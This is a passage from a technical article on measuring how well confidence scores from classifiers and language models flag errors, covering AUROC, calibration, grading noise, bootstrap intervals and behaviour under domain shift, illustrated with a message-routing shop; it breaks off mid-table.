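AUROC does not show how many errors the shop's employees would catch. If they have time to check the two lowest-confidence messages in every ten, they catch two of the three errors. A different signal might put the errors at ranks 6, 7 and 8, where rank 10 is the least confident. Its AUROC is also 15/21, but employees who check two messages would catch no errors. If they check five, they would catch all three errors with the second signal and still only two with the first. A shop that knows how many messages its employees can check should measure the share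 of errors they would catch by checking that many.

The risk–coverage curve plots the error rate among answered messages (the risk) against the answer rate, which papers on abstention call coverage. This is unrelated to the coverage of conformal sets. If the shop answers only the most confident message, the error rate is zero. It is 50% for the top two, 12.5% for the top eight and 30% for all ten. The area under this curve (AURC) is the average of the ten error rates, one for each possible number of answered messages. Here it is 0.224, and lower values are better.

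These measures treat each output as right or wrong, but translations and summaries vary by degree. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, point out that AUROC then requires a quality threshold, which researchers have chosen rather arbitrarily. They use the prediction-rejection ratio instead:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{signal}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{random}}}.$$

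Each $A$ is the area under a curve of the average quality of the remaining outputs as the system rejects more of them. The oracle always rejects the worst output first. With accuracy as the measure of quality, each area is one minus the corresponding AURC. For the ten predictions, the area is 0.776 for the signal, 0.700 for random rejection and 0.935 for the oracle, so PRR is 0.32. PRR is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 on average for a random one.

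### Measures of probability

ECE sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its share of the $n$ predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|.$$

With two bins of five predictions, the upper bin has a mean confidence of 0.926 and an accuracy of 0.80, and the lower bin has a mean confidence of 0.63 and an accuracy of 0.60. The gaps are 0.126 and 0.030, so ECE is 0.078. With five bins of two, ECE is 0.31 for the same predictions. Bins of two are too small to estimate accuracy, while bins of five average the error at 0.96 with four correct answers. An ECE is hard to interpret unless the developer also reports the number of bins and how many predictions each contains.

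The Brier score needs no bins. It averages the squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome $o_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - o_i)^2.$$

The Brier score here is 0.173, and more than half of that comes from the error made with 0.96 confidence. Giving every message a confidence of 0.7 would score 0.21. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so no other report scores better on average than the true probability. ECE lacks this property, since the constant 0.7 would score a perfect zero.

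| Measure | Ten predictions | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.71 | Which signal to use, before anyone has chosen a threshold |
| Errors caught with two checks | 2 of 3 | How many employees to assign to checking |
| Error rate at 80% answered | 12.5% | Whether to automate that share of messages |
| AURC | 0.224 | Which combination of classifier and signal to use |
| PRR | 0.32 | Which signal to use when quality varies by degree |
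| ECE, two bins | 0.078 | Whether to show the score to people as a probability |
| Brier score | 0.173 | Which of several probability estimates to use |

To weigh costs, the shop needs confidence scores that are real probabilities. If a misrouted message costs £10 and a check costs £1, a check is worthwhile when the chance of an error exceeds 10%, so the shop should check every message with confidence below 0.9. This rule works only if messages scored 0.9 are routed correctly about 90% of the time.

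### Pooling familiar and unfamiliar messages

Suppose the shop tests 100 British messages and 100 Indian ones. The classifier gives every British message a confidence of 0.9 and gets 10 wrong. It gives every Indian message a confidence of 0.7 and gets 60 wrong. All the scores within each country are tied, so the AUROC for each country is 0.50.

Pooling the two groups gives 130 right and 70 wrong predictions, or 9,100 pairs of one right and one wrong prediction. In 5,400 pairs, a right British prediction ranks above a wrong Indian one. In 400, a right Indian prediction ranks below a wrong British one. The other 3,300 pairs are ties, which count half. The pooled AUROC is therefore (5,400 + 1,650)/9,100, or 0.77, even though the score only identifies the country.

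The pooled figure also depends on the mixture of messages. With 900 British messages instead of 100 and the same error rates, it would be 0.68. Pooling can make a good signal look bad. If right predictions scored 0.7 and wrong ones 0.6 in Britain, while right predictions scored 0.9 and wrong ones 0.8 in India, AUROC would be a perfect 1.00 in each country but 0.41 in the original pool.

The pooled AUROC of 0.77 is still useful if all 200 messages share a queue and employees can check only half, because checking the Indian ones catches 60 of the 70 errors. But it doesn't help an employee in Mumbai, who sees only Indian messages and can't tell which to check. Developers should report AUROC for each domain as well as for the pool.

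The same thing can happen between questions. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty with ten answers each. One confidence score used only the difficulty of the question, so it gave all ten answers to a question the same confidence. It still had an AUROC of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.01. Such a score could help decide which questions to pass to a person, but not which of several answers to send.

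### Good averages with bad scores

Real signals can rank well and still be badly calibrated, like the earlier scores of 0.99 for right routings and 0.97 for wrong ones. Xia and colleagues tested ten confidence methods on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and averaged the results over 11 language models. A score built from the probabilities of the answer's tokens had the second-highest AUROC, 0.86, but an ECE of 0.58. Another, computed from the models' attention patterns, had an ECE of only 0.05 but an AUROC of 0.61. The first would be better for ordering a queue, though its values would need correcting before anyone used them to weigh costs.

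ECE can be low even when the most confident predictions are often wrong. Suppose 950 of 1,000 messages get a confidence of 0.70 and 70% of them are right. The other 50 get 0.99, but only 30 are right. Confidence in the top bin exceeds accuracy by 0.39, but that bin holds only 5% of the messages, so ECE is about 0.02. If the shop automatically answers messages with confidence above 0.9, 40% of those answers will be wrong. Reports should therefore list the top bin's accuracy separately, together with the number of messages in it.

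ECE can also be low in the opposite case, when nearly every score falls in the top bin, much as the constant score of 0.85 was calibrated but uninformative. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in real models. Models trained to follow instructions often put nearly all their probability on one answer option. In one pair of results, the one with the lower ECE showed no meaningful relationship between accuracy and confidence, while in the other, accuracy rose clearly with confidence. The paper recommends using ECE only alongside other measures and plots of accuracy against confidence.

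AURC has a different problem. It changes with the classifier's accuracy even when the quality of the signal stays the same. In the pooling example, the scores cannot rank anything within either country. If the shop breaks ties at random, the expected AURC equals the error rate, which is 0.10 for Britain and 0.60 for India. Subtracting the AURC of a perfect ranking, a common correction, still leaves about 0.09 and 0.36. PRR, by contrast, is zero on average in both countries.

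AURC also weights high-confidence errors heavily. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) show in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that it can improve while both accuracy and AUROC get worse. In the ten-prediction example, the error at rank 2 contributes 86% of the AURC of 0.224, because it counts in nine of the ten error rates, including those computed over only a few predictions. If a second system instead makes four errors, at ranks 5, 6, 7 and 9, accuracy falls from 70% to 60% and AUROC from 0.714 to 0.708, but AURC improves to 0.218.

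Their alternative, AUGRC, divides the number of accepted errors by all messages, not only by the answered ones. For right-or-wrong answers it can be computed from accuracy and AUROC:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,\text{acc}\,(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2.$$

AUGRC is the share of messages that are both wrong and accepted, averaged over all answer rates. The first system scores 0.105 and the second 0.150, so AUGRC ranks them correctly. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 signals on five of six image datasets. Traub and colleagues also looked at the most confident errors of two signals on one dataset and found that the images were ambiguous or had wrong labels. The shop should recheck the labels of its most confident errors, since one mislabelled message with high confidence can dominate AURC.

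### Mistakes in the grading

All these measures require knowing which answers are right. For routing, an employee can usually judge this. A chatbot's free-text answers are harder to mark, and researchers usually use a program to mark them.

Random grading mistakes pull AUROC towards 0.5. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) give a simple formula for this in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*:

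$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = (1-2p)\,\text{AUROC} + p.$$

If the grader is wrong about the same proportion $p$ of the answers it marks right and of those it marks wrong, and its mistakes are unrelated to the confidence score, then with $p = 0.1$, true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 are measured as 0.74 and 0.66. Both signals look worse than they are, but the better one still ranks first.

Grading mistakes do more harm when they depend on something the signal also uses. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that such mistakes can change how the signals rank, and they identify answer length as a common cause. Many studies grade with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. The usual version combines the shared proportion of the answer (precision,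 $P$) and the shared proportion of the reference (recall, $R$) into an F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$.

Suppose the reference answer is "14 days". The chatbot's correct answer, "You will have the refund in 14 days", shares two of its eight words with the reference, so precision is 0.25, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.40. The wrong answer "7 days" shares one of its two words and gets an F1 of 0.50. If the passing threshold is 0.5, the correct answer fails and the wrong one passes. Sequence probability also favors the shorter, wrong answer, because it shrinks with every token. At a probability of 0.9 per word, the correct sentence gets 0.43 and "7 days" gets 0.81. This pair raises AUROC because the confidence score ranks the two answers in the same order as the grades, although that order is wrong.

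Santilli and colleagues measured the effect with eight confidence methods, seven graders, four models and four sets of questions. Counting the words or characters in an answer competed well with the other methods under graders that compare words or sentence vectors, but it came last when a language model did the grading. On 450 answers that people had also marked, the language-model graders agreed best with the human verdicts.

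*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares ROUGE-L with a language-model judge on three sets of questions. The largest change was for perplexity, a score based on the average log-probability of the tokens. When the 7-billion-parameter Mistral answered real Google queries, perplexity's AUROC fell from 0.852 under ROUGE-L to 0.584 under the judge. The paper reports a 45.9% drop because it divides by the lower figure, but the drop from the original value is 31%. Semantic entropy fell less, from 0.836 to 0.729, and a few signals on another model scored higher under the judge. Repeating the sentences of Mistral's answers four times also raised an AUROC under ROUGE-L from 0.852 to 0.964, though the repetition added no new information.

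In that study, people checked 200 answers, and the agreement scores were 0.72 for the judge and 0.14 for ROUGE-L. These scores overstate the judge's advantage over ROUGE-L on ordinary answers, because the researchers chose the sample to include many cases where the two disagreed.

Language-model judges also vary. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that with a single judge, the standard deviation of a signal's AUROC could reach 0.04, as large as many differences between published methods. Averaging the AUROCs from four judges roughly halved it, and using more than about ten added little. They also measured how much a researcher could make a method look better by choosing the grader. The lowest token probability in an answer ranked among the top three signals in 12.5% of cases under their reference grading, and in 50% under the most favourable grader. A developer should therefore choose the grader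 before seeing the results, and check it against human verdicts on a sample from each domain. The judge should also be a different model from any used in the signal, because the two could otherwise make the same mistakes.

Answer length can still help flag errors when grading improves. In *The Illusion of Progress*, answers that the judge marked wrong tended to be longer. The average length of ten sampled answers from Mistral had an AUROC of 0.71, close to semantic entropy's 0.73 and above perplexity's 0.64. This seems to conflict with Santilli and colleagues, who ranked length last, but they used other models and prompts, and models differ in how they write when they are wrong. Whether length is a real clue or an artefact of grading may therefore depend on the chatbot.

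Testing output length as a signal in its own right shows whether a score that takes more compute adds anything, and computing AUROC within bands of similar length removes most of length's influence. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) computes AUROC within such bands for two detectors, the Latent Critic and the External Judge. The Latent Critic scored higher in all four bands. Among the longest tenth of outputs, its AUROC was 0.865 ± 0.080 and the External Judge's was 0.803 ± 0.106, but that group has only 31 outputs, too few to tell which detector is better there.

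Breaking results down by output length can also change which signal looks best. Vashurin and colleagues combined several tasks and found that sequence probability had a PRR of 0.71 on outputs of one or two characters but only 0.26 on outputs longer than 210 characters. A score that measures how much sampled answers support one another had a PRR of 0.64 on the short outputs and 0.63 on the long ones. The short and long outputs came largely from different tasks, so length may not explain the whole difference.

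### Intervals and comparisons when errors are few

*When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang et al., 2026) tested answer entropy, computed from five sampled answers, on four language models. Each model received the same 130 prompts: 50 school mathematics problems, 50 multiple-choice questions and 30 instructions with a strict format. For GPT-4o, AUROC was 0.643, with a 95% interval from 0.514 to 0.768, so the signal could be almost worthless or fairly good at catching errors.

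The interval is wide because GPT-4o made so few mistakes. Its accuracies of 96%, 76% and 100% on the three tasks imply 2, 12 and 0 errors. Most of these 14 errors were on multiple-choice questions, so the overall figure mainly describes that task. Arana and colleagues attribute the low end of the interval to the model's high accuracy, not to a failure of the signal. High accuracy explains the width, but it is not evidence that the signal works. Halving the interval's width would take about four times as many errors, or roughly 520 prompts at the same error rate.

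They computed the interval with the bootstrap, which estimates how much a result would vary between test sets by resampling the one available:

1. Draw as many items from the test set as it contains, putting each item back after drawing it.
2. Compute AUROC on the drawn items, counting repeated items as often as they appear.
3. Repeat this at least 1,000 times.
4. Sort the results and take the values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%.

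One draw from the ten predictions might contain those ranked 1, 2, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 9 and 10. Five of these are right and five are wrong, and 17 of the 25 right-wrong pairs are in the correct order, so AUROC is 0.68. Another draw might contain no errors, which leaves AUROC undefined. This happens in 2.8% of draws here ($0.7^{10}$), and would happen in 13% of draws for GPT-4o's mathematics problems alone, which have 2 errors in 50. Frequent undefined results are a sign that the test has too few errors for an AUROC.

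The draws should match the way the shop collected its data. If some customers wrote several messages, the shop should draw customers and keep each one's messages together, because related messages carry less information than independent ones. It should also draw British and Indian messages separately, so that each group keeps its size. The bootstrap can't make up for kinds of message that the test lacks. If the test contains no messages in mixed Hindi and English, the draws won't either.

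To compare two signals, the shop should compute both AUROCs on every draw and record the difference, because the same hard messages affect both signals. Suppose the AUROCs are 0.80 and 0.74, each with a standard error of 0.06, and their correlation across draws is 0.9. Their separate intervals, about 0.68 to 0.92 and 0.62 to 0.86, overlap heavily. But the standard error of the difference is $0.06\sqrt{2(1-0.9)}$, or 0.027, so the interval for the difference runs from about 0.01 to 0.11 and excludes zero.

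Overlapping intervals do not show that two signals are equally good. Arana and colleagues concluded from such an overlap that answer entropy and semantic entropy were equally good, without reporting an interval for the difference. On GPT-4o, the two signals had AUROCs of 0.643 and 0.609, yet the study gives the same interval for both. They may well be equivalent in this test, because the study's version of semantic entropy grouped answers by exact match after tidying the format, which makes it nearly the same calculation as answer entropy.

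Across all four models, the five samples agreed in 421 of the 520 combinations of prompt and model, and 40 of those answers were wrong. The other 99 answers included 61 errors. Checking every answer with any disagreement would therefore mean reviewing 19% of the answers and would catch 60% of the errors. Checking more answers would find more errors only by chance, because the remaining answers all have an entropy of zero and the signal cannot rank them.

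### Confidence when the prompt changes

A language model's confidence may depend on the wording of the instruction. Suppose the model gives the same answer with confidence 0.85 when told "Answer the question" and 0.65 when told "Provide an answer to the question". A system that sends messages to an employee when confidence is below 0.8 would send this one only under the second wording. AUROC and ECE computed for a single prompt can't show this sensitivity to wording.

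Xia and colleagues measured it with ten versions of an instruction, keeping the question fixed and turning off random sampling. For each question, they took the versions that produced an answer with the same meaning as the default one and calculated the standard deviation of the confidence scores. Their robustness measure is one minus the average of these standard deviations over $N$ questions:

$$\text{robustness} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{SD}_i.$$

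Suppose five versions give confidences of 0.90, 0.88, 0.92, 0.60 and 0.90. The standard deviation is 0.12, so the robustness is 0.88. On PopQA and on a set of science questions, all ten methods had an average robustness of at least 0.89 across the models.

These high values do not show that a score is useful for catching errors. A score that never changes has a robustness of 1, and one that stays between 0.90 and 0.95 has a robustness of at least 0.975, even if each rewording puts the answers in a completely different order. The calculation also leaves out the versions that change the answer, which may matter most to a customer. The shop should also measure how often a rewording changes the answer, how often it moves a message across the review threshold, and how much AUROC varies between versions.

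Xia and colleagues address part of this problem by also measuring whether confidence changes when the answer does. They sampled ten answers per question and grouped them by meaning. To calculate sensitivity, they took the average difference in confidence between the most common answer and the rarest, then subtracted the average difference among samples of the most common answer. For example, if two samples of "14 days" get confidence scores of 0.80 and 0.82 and one of "7 days" gets 0.30, the averages are 0.51 and 0.01, so sensitivity is 0.50.

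On the same two sets of questions, no method scored above 0.25. One probe scored zero because it read the model's internal state at the end of the question, before there was any answer to assess. Sensitivity can be measured without knowing the correct answers, which makes it easier to use on unfamiliar text, but it ignores the direction of the change. A method that gave "7 days" the higher confidence could score just as well, so labelled errors are still needed to test whether the signal catches them.

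These tests changed only the instruction, but the shop's customers also word their messages differently. To test the effect of wording, employees could rewrite a sample of Indian messages without changing the meaning, for example by spelling out abbreviations or replacing Hindi words with English ones. If confidence rises sharply while the chosen team stays the same, the score responds to writing style, and a threshold would send some customers' messages to review more often for no good reason.

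## What tests show for fine-tuned classifiers and extractors

Developers usually build a classifier like the shop's by fine-tuning, which means taking a model trained on general text and training it further on labelled examples of one task. They build extractors, which pick out names or answers within a text, the same way. These models' confidence scores usually separate right outputs from wrong ones less well on unfamiliar text than on familiar text. How much worse the scores get at this, and which score worsens least, varies from test to test.

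### Softmax confidence in question answering

Kamath and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early transformer, on the question-answering dataset SQuAD. It answered 81% of SQuAD questions correctly, but only 18% to 48% of the questions in each of five other datasets. Its maximum softmax probability (MSP) was lower on unfamiliar questions, but didn't fall enough to match the drop in accuracy. Answers with an MSP of 0.6 were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and about 45% of the time elsewhere, so a single threshold accepted too many answers to unfamiliar questions and too few to familiar ones.

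Their calibrator, a simple trained predictor of correctness, is a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) with seven inputs: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five highest softmax probabilities. At 80% accuracy, the system answered 56.1% of questions with the calibrator and 48.2% with the MSP. The gain came from the familiar SQuAD questions, of which it answered roughly 76% with the calibrator and 59% with the MSP. On the unfamiliar half, it answered 36% with the calibrator and 37% with the MSP, and 60% and 58% of those answers were right, well below the 80% accuracy across all answered questions.

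When all test questions came from one source, familiar or unfamiliar, the calibrator had almost no advantage over the MSP. So the MSP's main weakness in this test was in comparing answers across sources. Passage length helped the calibrator here because it differs between datasets. Without passage length as an input, the calibrator's answer rate fell to 51.7%.

The choice of known shift also mattered. TriviaQA examples helped most with SearchQA, and vice versa, because both use snippets from web pages. No other dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. A trial in Ireland might improve the shop's scores in India only if Irish and Indian messages differ from British ones in similar ways.

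Some of the apparent overconfidence came from strict marking. Kamath and colleagues inspected 100 confident errors on TriviaQA and judged 62 of them to be acceptable answers that the marking scheme had rejected. They also tried dropout at test time, which runs the model repeatedly on the same question with random parts of the network switched off. Averaging the probabilities from 30 runs gave an answer rate of 57.5%, slightly better than the calibrator's, but using the variance between runs gave only 24.5%.

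### A wider comparison

In *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022) tested whether such improvements hold in general. They fine-tuned BERT for question answering, for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and for recognising duplicate questions or sentences, using 17 datasets. They compared the MSP with dropout, several calibrators, and label smoothing, which trains a classifier on slightly softened labels to discourage extreme probabilities. The table gives AURC as a percentage (lower is better) for the MSP, dropout with 30 runs, and a calibrator like the one above. "Adversarial" datasets contain examples designed to mislead a model.

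| Training data | Unfamiliar: MSP | Dropout | Calibrator | Adversarial: MSP | Dropout | Calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP, duplicate questions | 31.7 | 23.6 | 31.1 | 60.9 | 62.5 | 61.2 |
| MRPC, duplicate sentences | 40.5 | 38.2 | 39.8 | 63.9 | 65.6 | 65.0 |
| SNLI, entailment | 23.3 | 23.8 | 22.5 | 32.4 | 32.5 | 33.0 |
| MNLI, entailment | 16.5 | 16.2 | 14.2 | 28.4 | 29.2 | 29.6 |
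| DNLI, entailment in dialogue | 53.6 | 53.7 | 52.4 | 51.9 | 53.2 | 52.9 |
| SQuAD, questions | 46.7 | 44.4 | 45.9 | 33.7 | 33.1 | 33.3 |

The calibrator beat the MSP on unfamiliar text in all six rows, but never by more than 2.3 points. Dropout's one large gain was on duplicate questions. On adversarial text, both methods did worse than the MSP in five of the six rows. Varshney and colleagues concluded that no method beats the MSP consistently and considerably. A calibrator given the whole text instead of a few summary features did much worse, with an AURC of 60.3 on unfamiliar questions after training on SQuAD.

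These results are compatible with the earlier gain from the calibrator. Varshney and colleagues fitted their calibrators on familiar data only and scored each unfamiliar dataset on its own, with no familiar questions mixed in. Kamath and colleagues also found little difference when the test questions came from one source. A calibrator is therefore most likely to help the shop when British and Indian messages share a queue and the shop has labelled examples of some other shift.

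On familiar data, the comparison also includes one large gain, on DNLI, where the calibrator cut AURC from 7.4 to 3.9. It did so because it used the predicted label as an input, and the classifier was right on 94% of its "entailment" predictions but only 76% of its "neutral" ones. The predicted label would be misleading if a different label became the error-prone one after a shift.

### Scarce data and other languages

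Most of these tests used English and large training sets, but *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP* (Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2022) compared eight models in three languages and varied the amount of training data. In English, the models classified spoken requests to a dialogue system. In Danish, they found names in news and then in tweets. In Finnish, they labelled parts of speech in a standard collection of text and then in hospital records, online forums, tweets and poetry.

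Three of the models were versions of BERT, and five were LSTMs, older recurrent networks trained from scratch. For each word or word piece, the researchers compared the model's uncertainty with its loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives the right label less probability. They used Kendall's τ to measure agreement between the two, which is 1 if the words rank in the same order on both and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The table shows each model's best uncertainty score.

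| Model | Danish news | Danish tweets | Finnish, familiar | Finnish, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with a density model | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| BERT with dropout | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Single LSTM | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Ensemble of LSTMs | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.19 |

Ulmer and colleagues concluded that fine-tuned models give better uncertainty estimates on familiar text, while LSTMs give more reliable ones on unfamiliar text. The Danish results fit this description, but the Danish test contains only 109 tweets. The Finnish results fit it poorly, because the LSTMs declined there too and the better BERT model stayed ahead of them. High agreement doesn't make a model useful. A third kind of LSTM had the highest τ on the Danish tweets, 0.55, but was very poor at finding names, with a label-averaged F1 score of 0.07.

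More training data did not reliably improve the uncertainty signals. On the Danish tweets, uncertainty tracked loss best in the models trained on the fewest sentences. Ulmer and colleagues suggest that longer fine-tuning makes a model lose features that would have raised its uncertainty, but they did not test this explanation.

Khallaf and Sharoff (2026), in *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, fine-tuned a multilingual BERT to tell simple sentences from complex ones in Arabic, English, French, Hindi and Russian. Its average F1 score fell from 0.83 on the original collection to 0.68 on encyclopedia articles, some of them in languages not used in fine-tuning. Rejecting the 10% of predictions with the lowest MSP raised F1 from 0.81 to 0.85 on familiar text, but the gains were smaller and less stable on Catalan and Spanish text from new sources.

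Khallaf and Sharoff compared nine methods and found that the Mahalanobis distance was the most consistent overall. On unfamiliar text, however, rejecting predictions by this and other distance scores sometimes lowered F1, which means the system was discarding sentences it had classified well. Averaging over 20 dropout runs still performed comparatively well, but it took 21 seconds per test portion, compared with 1.6 for the MSP. As in the wider comparison, the MSP and entropy were hard to beat on familiar text.

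The threshold still needs testing after the probabilities are corrected. *UAT-LITE* (2026) tests temperature scaling on fine-tuned transformers with four strongly shifted datasets and thresholds of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Scaling reliably reduced ECE but did not always improve the results of answering only above the threshold. One reason is that scaling compresses the scores, so fewer predictions exceed a high threshold. A shop that corrects its scores but keeps its old threshold of 0.9 may therefore send many more messages to its staff.

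### When almost every prediction is near-certain

An MSP threshold can't flag errors if a model is equally confident about nearly everything. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* describes such a model, a version of RoBERTa (a more thoroughly trained relative of BERT) fine-tuned to estimate the probability that a machine wrote a text. The researchers trained it on nine of ten topics and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each topic.

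The detector gave 99.4% of the 10,000 test texts a probability of being machine-written that was either below 0.05 or above 0.95. Only 69% of these near-certain predictions were right. Almost all the errors were human texts judged to be machine-written, as 3,019 of the 5,000 human texts received a probability of at least 0.95. A person reviewing only the less certain predictions would have checked about 60 texts and missed about 3,000 errors.

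Yet the detector's average AUROC for separating machine texts from human ones was 0.934 on the new topics. Within a topic, machine texts still tended to score higher than human texts, even when both scored above 0.95. With a stricter threshold that wrongly flags only 1% of human texts on the new topic, the detector catches 59% of machine texts on average, compared with 80% on familiar data. Finding that threshold requires human texts from the new topic, which a developer may not have.

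### Extracting names from financial text

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, compared several confidence signals on one task, which was to extract people, organisations and locations from text. They trained models on 1,014 sentences from company filings to the US financial regulator, then tested them on 299 more from filings, 300 from financial news and 300 tweets on general topics.

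One model was BERT, which labels each word. The main alternative was Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small generative language model fine-tuned to write its answer in a fixed format. For a sentence about Apple, the correct output would be `{"entities": [{"text": "Apple Inc.", "type": "ORG"}]}`. The researchers trained each model three times with different random seeds and chose settings using only a separate set of filings.

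They computed five signals for the generative model. Sequence probability is the length-normalised probability of the whole output, including brackets, and token probability is the plain average of the same tokens' probabilities. Span probability uses only the tokens of the extracted name, and type probability uses only those of its label, such as "ORG". Self-consistency is the share of five sampled outputs that contain the same name with the same type. For BERT, they averaged the MSP over the words of the name. The AUROC columns show how well each signal separated correctly extracted names from wrong ones.

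| Model and signal | Filings | News | Tweets | ECE across the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MSP | 0.922 | 0.633 | 0.615 | 0.07–0.10 |
| Qwen, sequence probability | 0.839 | 0.661 | 0.626 | 0.51–0.59 |
| Qwen, token probability | 0.823 | 0.666 | 0.605 | 0.53–0.62 |
| Qwen, span probability | 0.801 | 0.690 | 0.721 | 0.36–0.41 |
| Qwen, type probability | 0.492 | 0.536 | 0.511 | 0.51–0.57 |
| Qwen, self-consistency | 0.690 | 0.671 | 0.682 | 0.10–0.12 |

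BERT's confidence was the best signal of errors on filings but weakened the most on news and tweets. Its expected calibration error (ECE) still improved slightly, from 0.102 on filings to 0.071 on news and 0.074 on tweets, while the share of extracted names that were correct fell from 67% to 39% and 35%. BERT's average confidence must have fallen roughly in line with its accuracy, but the scores no longer showed which names were wrong, a problem that a developer monitoring only ECE would have missed.

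For the generative model, sequence probability was the best signal on filings, while span probability was the best on tweets. On tweets, the 95% intervals for sequence probability (0.594 to 0.656) and span probability (0.695 to 0.748) do not overlap. Self-consistency had the best calibration of the five signals and changed least across the three kinds of text, but it needed six times as much computation, whereas span probability required no extra computation.

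Zheng and colleagues think predictable formatting makes sequence probability a weaker signal of errors. Once the model has learned the format, it gives brackets, quotation marks and field names a probability near 1 on any text. Even wrong extractions from tweets had an average sequence probability above 0.9. The chatbot's sentence about refunds had the same problem, since nine predictable tokens hid the low probability of "14".

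Compression alone would leave AUROC unchanged, since it doesn't reorder the outputs. The ranking gets worse when outputs contain different amounts of formatting. Suppose an output has a three-token name with a probability of 0.6 per token and 17 formatting tokens with 0.999 each. Its length-normalized sequence probability is 0.925. If another output has a three-token name with 0.7 per token but only nine formatting tokens, its score is 0.914, which is lower even though the model gave the name tokens higher probabilities.

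Giving all names in a sentence the same sequence probability may also contribute, because that score can't separate a right name from a wrong one beside it. The tweets contain about two names each, compared with about one per sentence in the filings and news. Span probability removes the formatting and gives each name its own score, and the experiment doesn't show which change helped more.

### What abstention achieved on filings, news and tweets

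The researchers also tested what happens when the system answers only for the sentences it is most confident about. They set each sentence's confidence to the lowest confidence among its extracted names, or to the sequence probability if the model extracted nothing. A sentence counted as wrong if it contained any mistake, including a missed name.

The generative model made errors on 34.3% of the filing sentences. Among the 40% with the highest span probability, the error rate was below 2% for every seed. That group has only about 120 sentences, so there were at most two errors per seed, and the true rate could be as high as about 6%.

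The model found about 102 of the 295 names in the filings but got about 196 sentences entirely right, so at least 90 of those sentences contained no names. The low error rate may therefore mostly reflect confidence that a sentence contains no names. When Zheng and colleagues ranked the extracted names rather than sentences and kept the top 60%, only 56% were correct, up from 40.5% without abstention. BERT did much better on filings, with 98.7% of the retained names correct when it kept half of them.

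On news, 58.8% of sentences had an error. When the system abstained on all but a small share of sentences, the error rate among those it answered fell to roughly 15% to 25%. On tweets, about 95% of sentences had an error, and no signal isolated a usefully large group with few errors. Span probability was still useful for ranking the extracted names. Keeping the 60% with the highest span probability raised the share of correct names from 31% to 43%, about as large a gain as on news. But the model extracted only about a quarter of the names in the tweets, and a confidence score on an extracted name doesn't indicate whether the model missed others.

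On news and tweets, the names with the strongest agreement between the model's five samples were right less often than some names with weaker agreement. The model tended to mistake prominent capitalised words for people or organisations in all five samples.

Low span probability did help flag invented names, which are names that do not appear in the source sentence. These made up 4% to 8% of the extracted names. The least confident third contained 67% of the invented names on tweets, 61% on filings and 39% on news. Searching the sentence for each extracted name is simpler and catches every invented one.

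The study's main limits are its small scale and the differences between its data sources. The models are small, the training set has only about a thousand sentences, and each test set has about 300. Different groups annotated the three sources under different rules, and the tweets are about general topics. The test therefore cannot separate the effect of informal writing from the effects of a new topic, a different period or different labelling rules. The researchers also excluded 2,179 of the 2,807 tweets because they contained types of names outside the three categories, though including them barely changed the generative model's results.

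A check with a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, supports only part of the result. Span probability was the best signal on filings, at 0.819, and self-consistency was the best on news and tweets, at 0.744 and 0.663. The order of the signals changed again, but span probability lost its large advantage on tweets, where it scored 0.638 against 0.637 for sequence probability. The check used one seed, so small differences mean little. The best signal on familiar text may not be the best on new text, but the results don't show that span probability will always replace it.

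### Recognising changes of background and meaning

Whether a signal recognises unfamiliar text is a separate matter, and the answer depends on what has changed. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora and colleagues distinguish background features, such as topic and style, from semantic features, which help determine the label. Writing these as $\phi_b$ and $\phi_s$, and assuming that the background is unrelated to the label, they show that

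$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(\phi_s \mid y)\,p(\phi_b \mid y)\,p(y) \propto p(\phi_s \mid y)\,p(y).$$

The background term is the same for every label, so it cancels. If a mention of Pune were equally likely for all four teams, it would not change an ideal classifier's probabilities, but it would still change a density score, which measures how probable the whole text is.

They tested this with a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier and with GPT-2, a language model that they trained further on the familiar text. The classifier supplied the MSP. GPT-2 supplied a score based on perplexity, which here is the average probability of the input's tokens, so text unlike the training data scores low. They used 14 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets, including these:

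| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Change | AUROC, GPT-2 | AUROC, MSP | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 news subjects | 36 other subjects | Meaning | 60 | 79 | No valid label |
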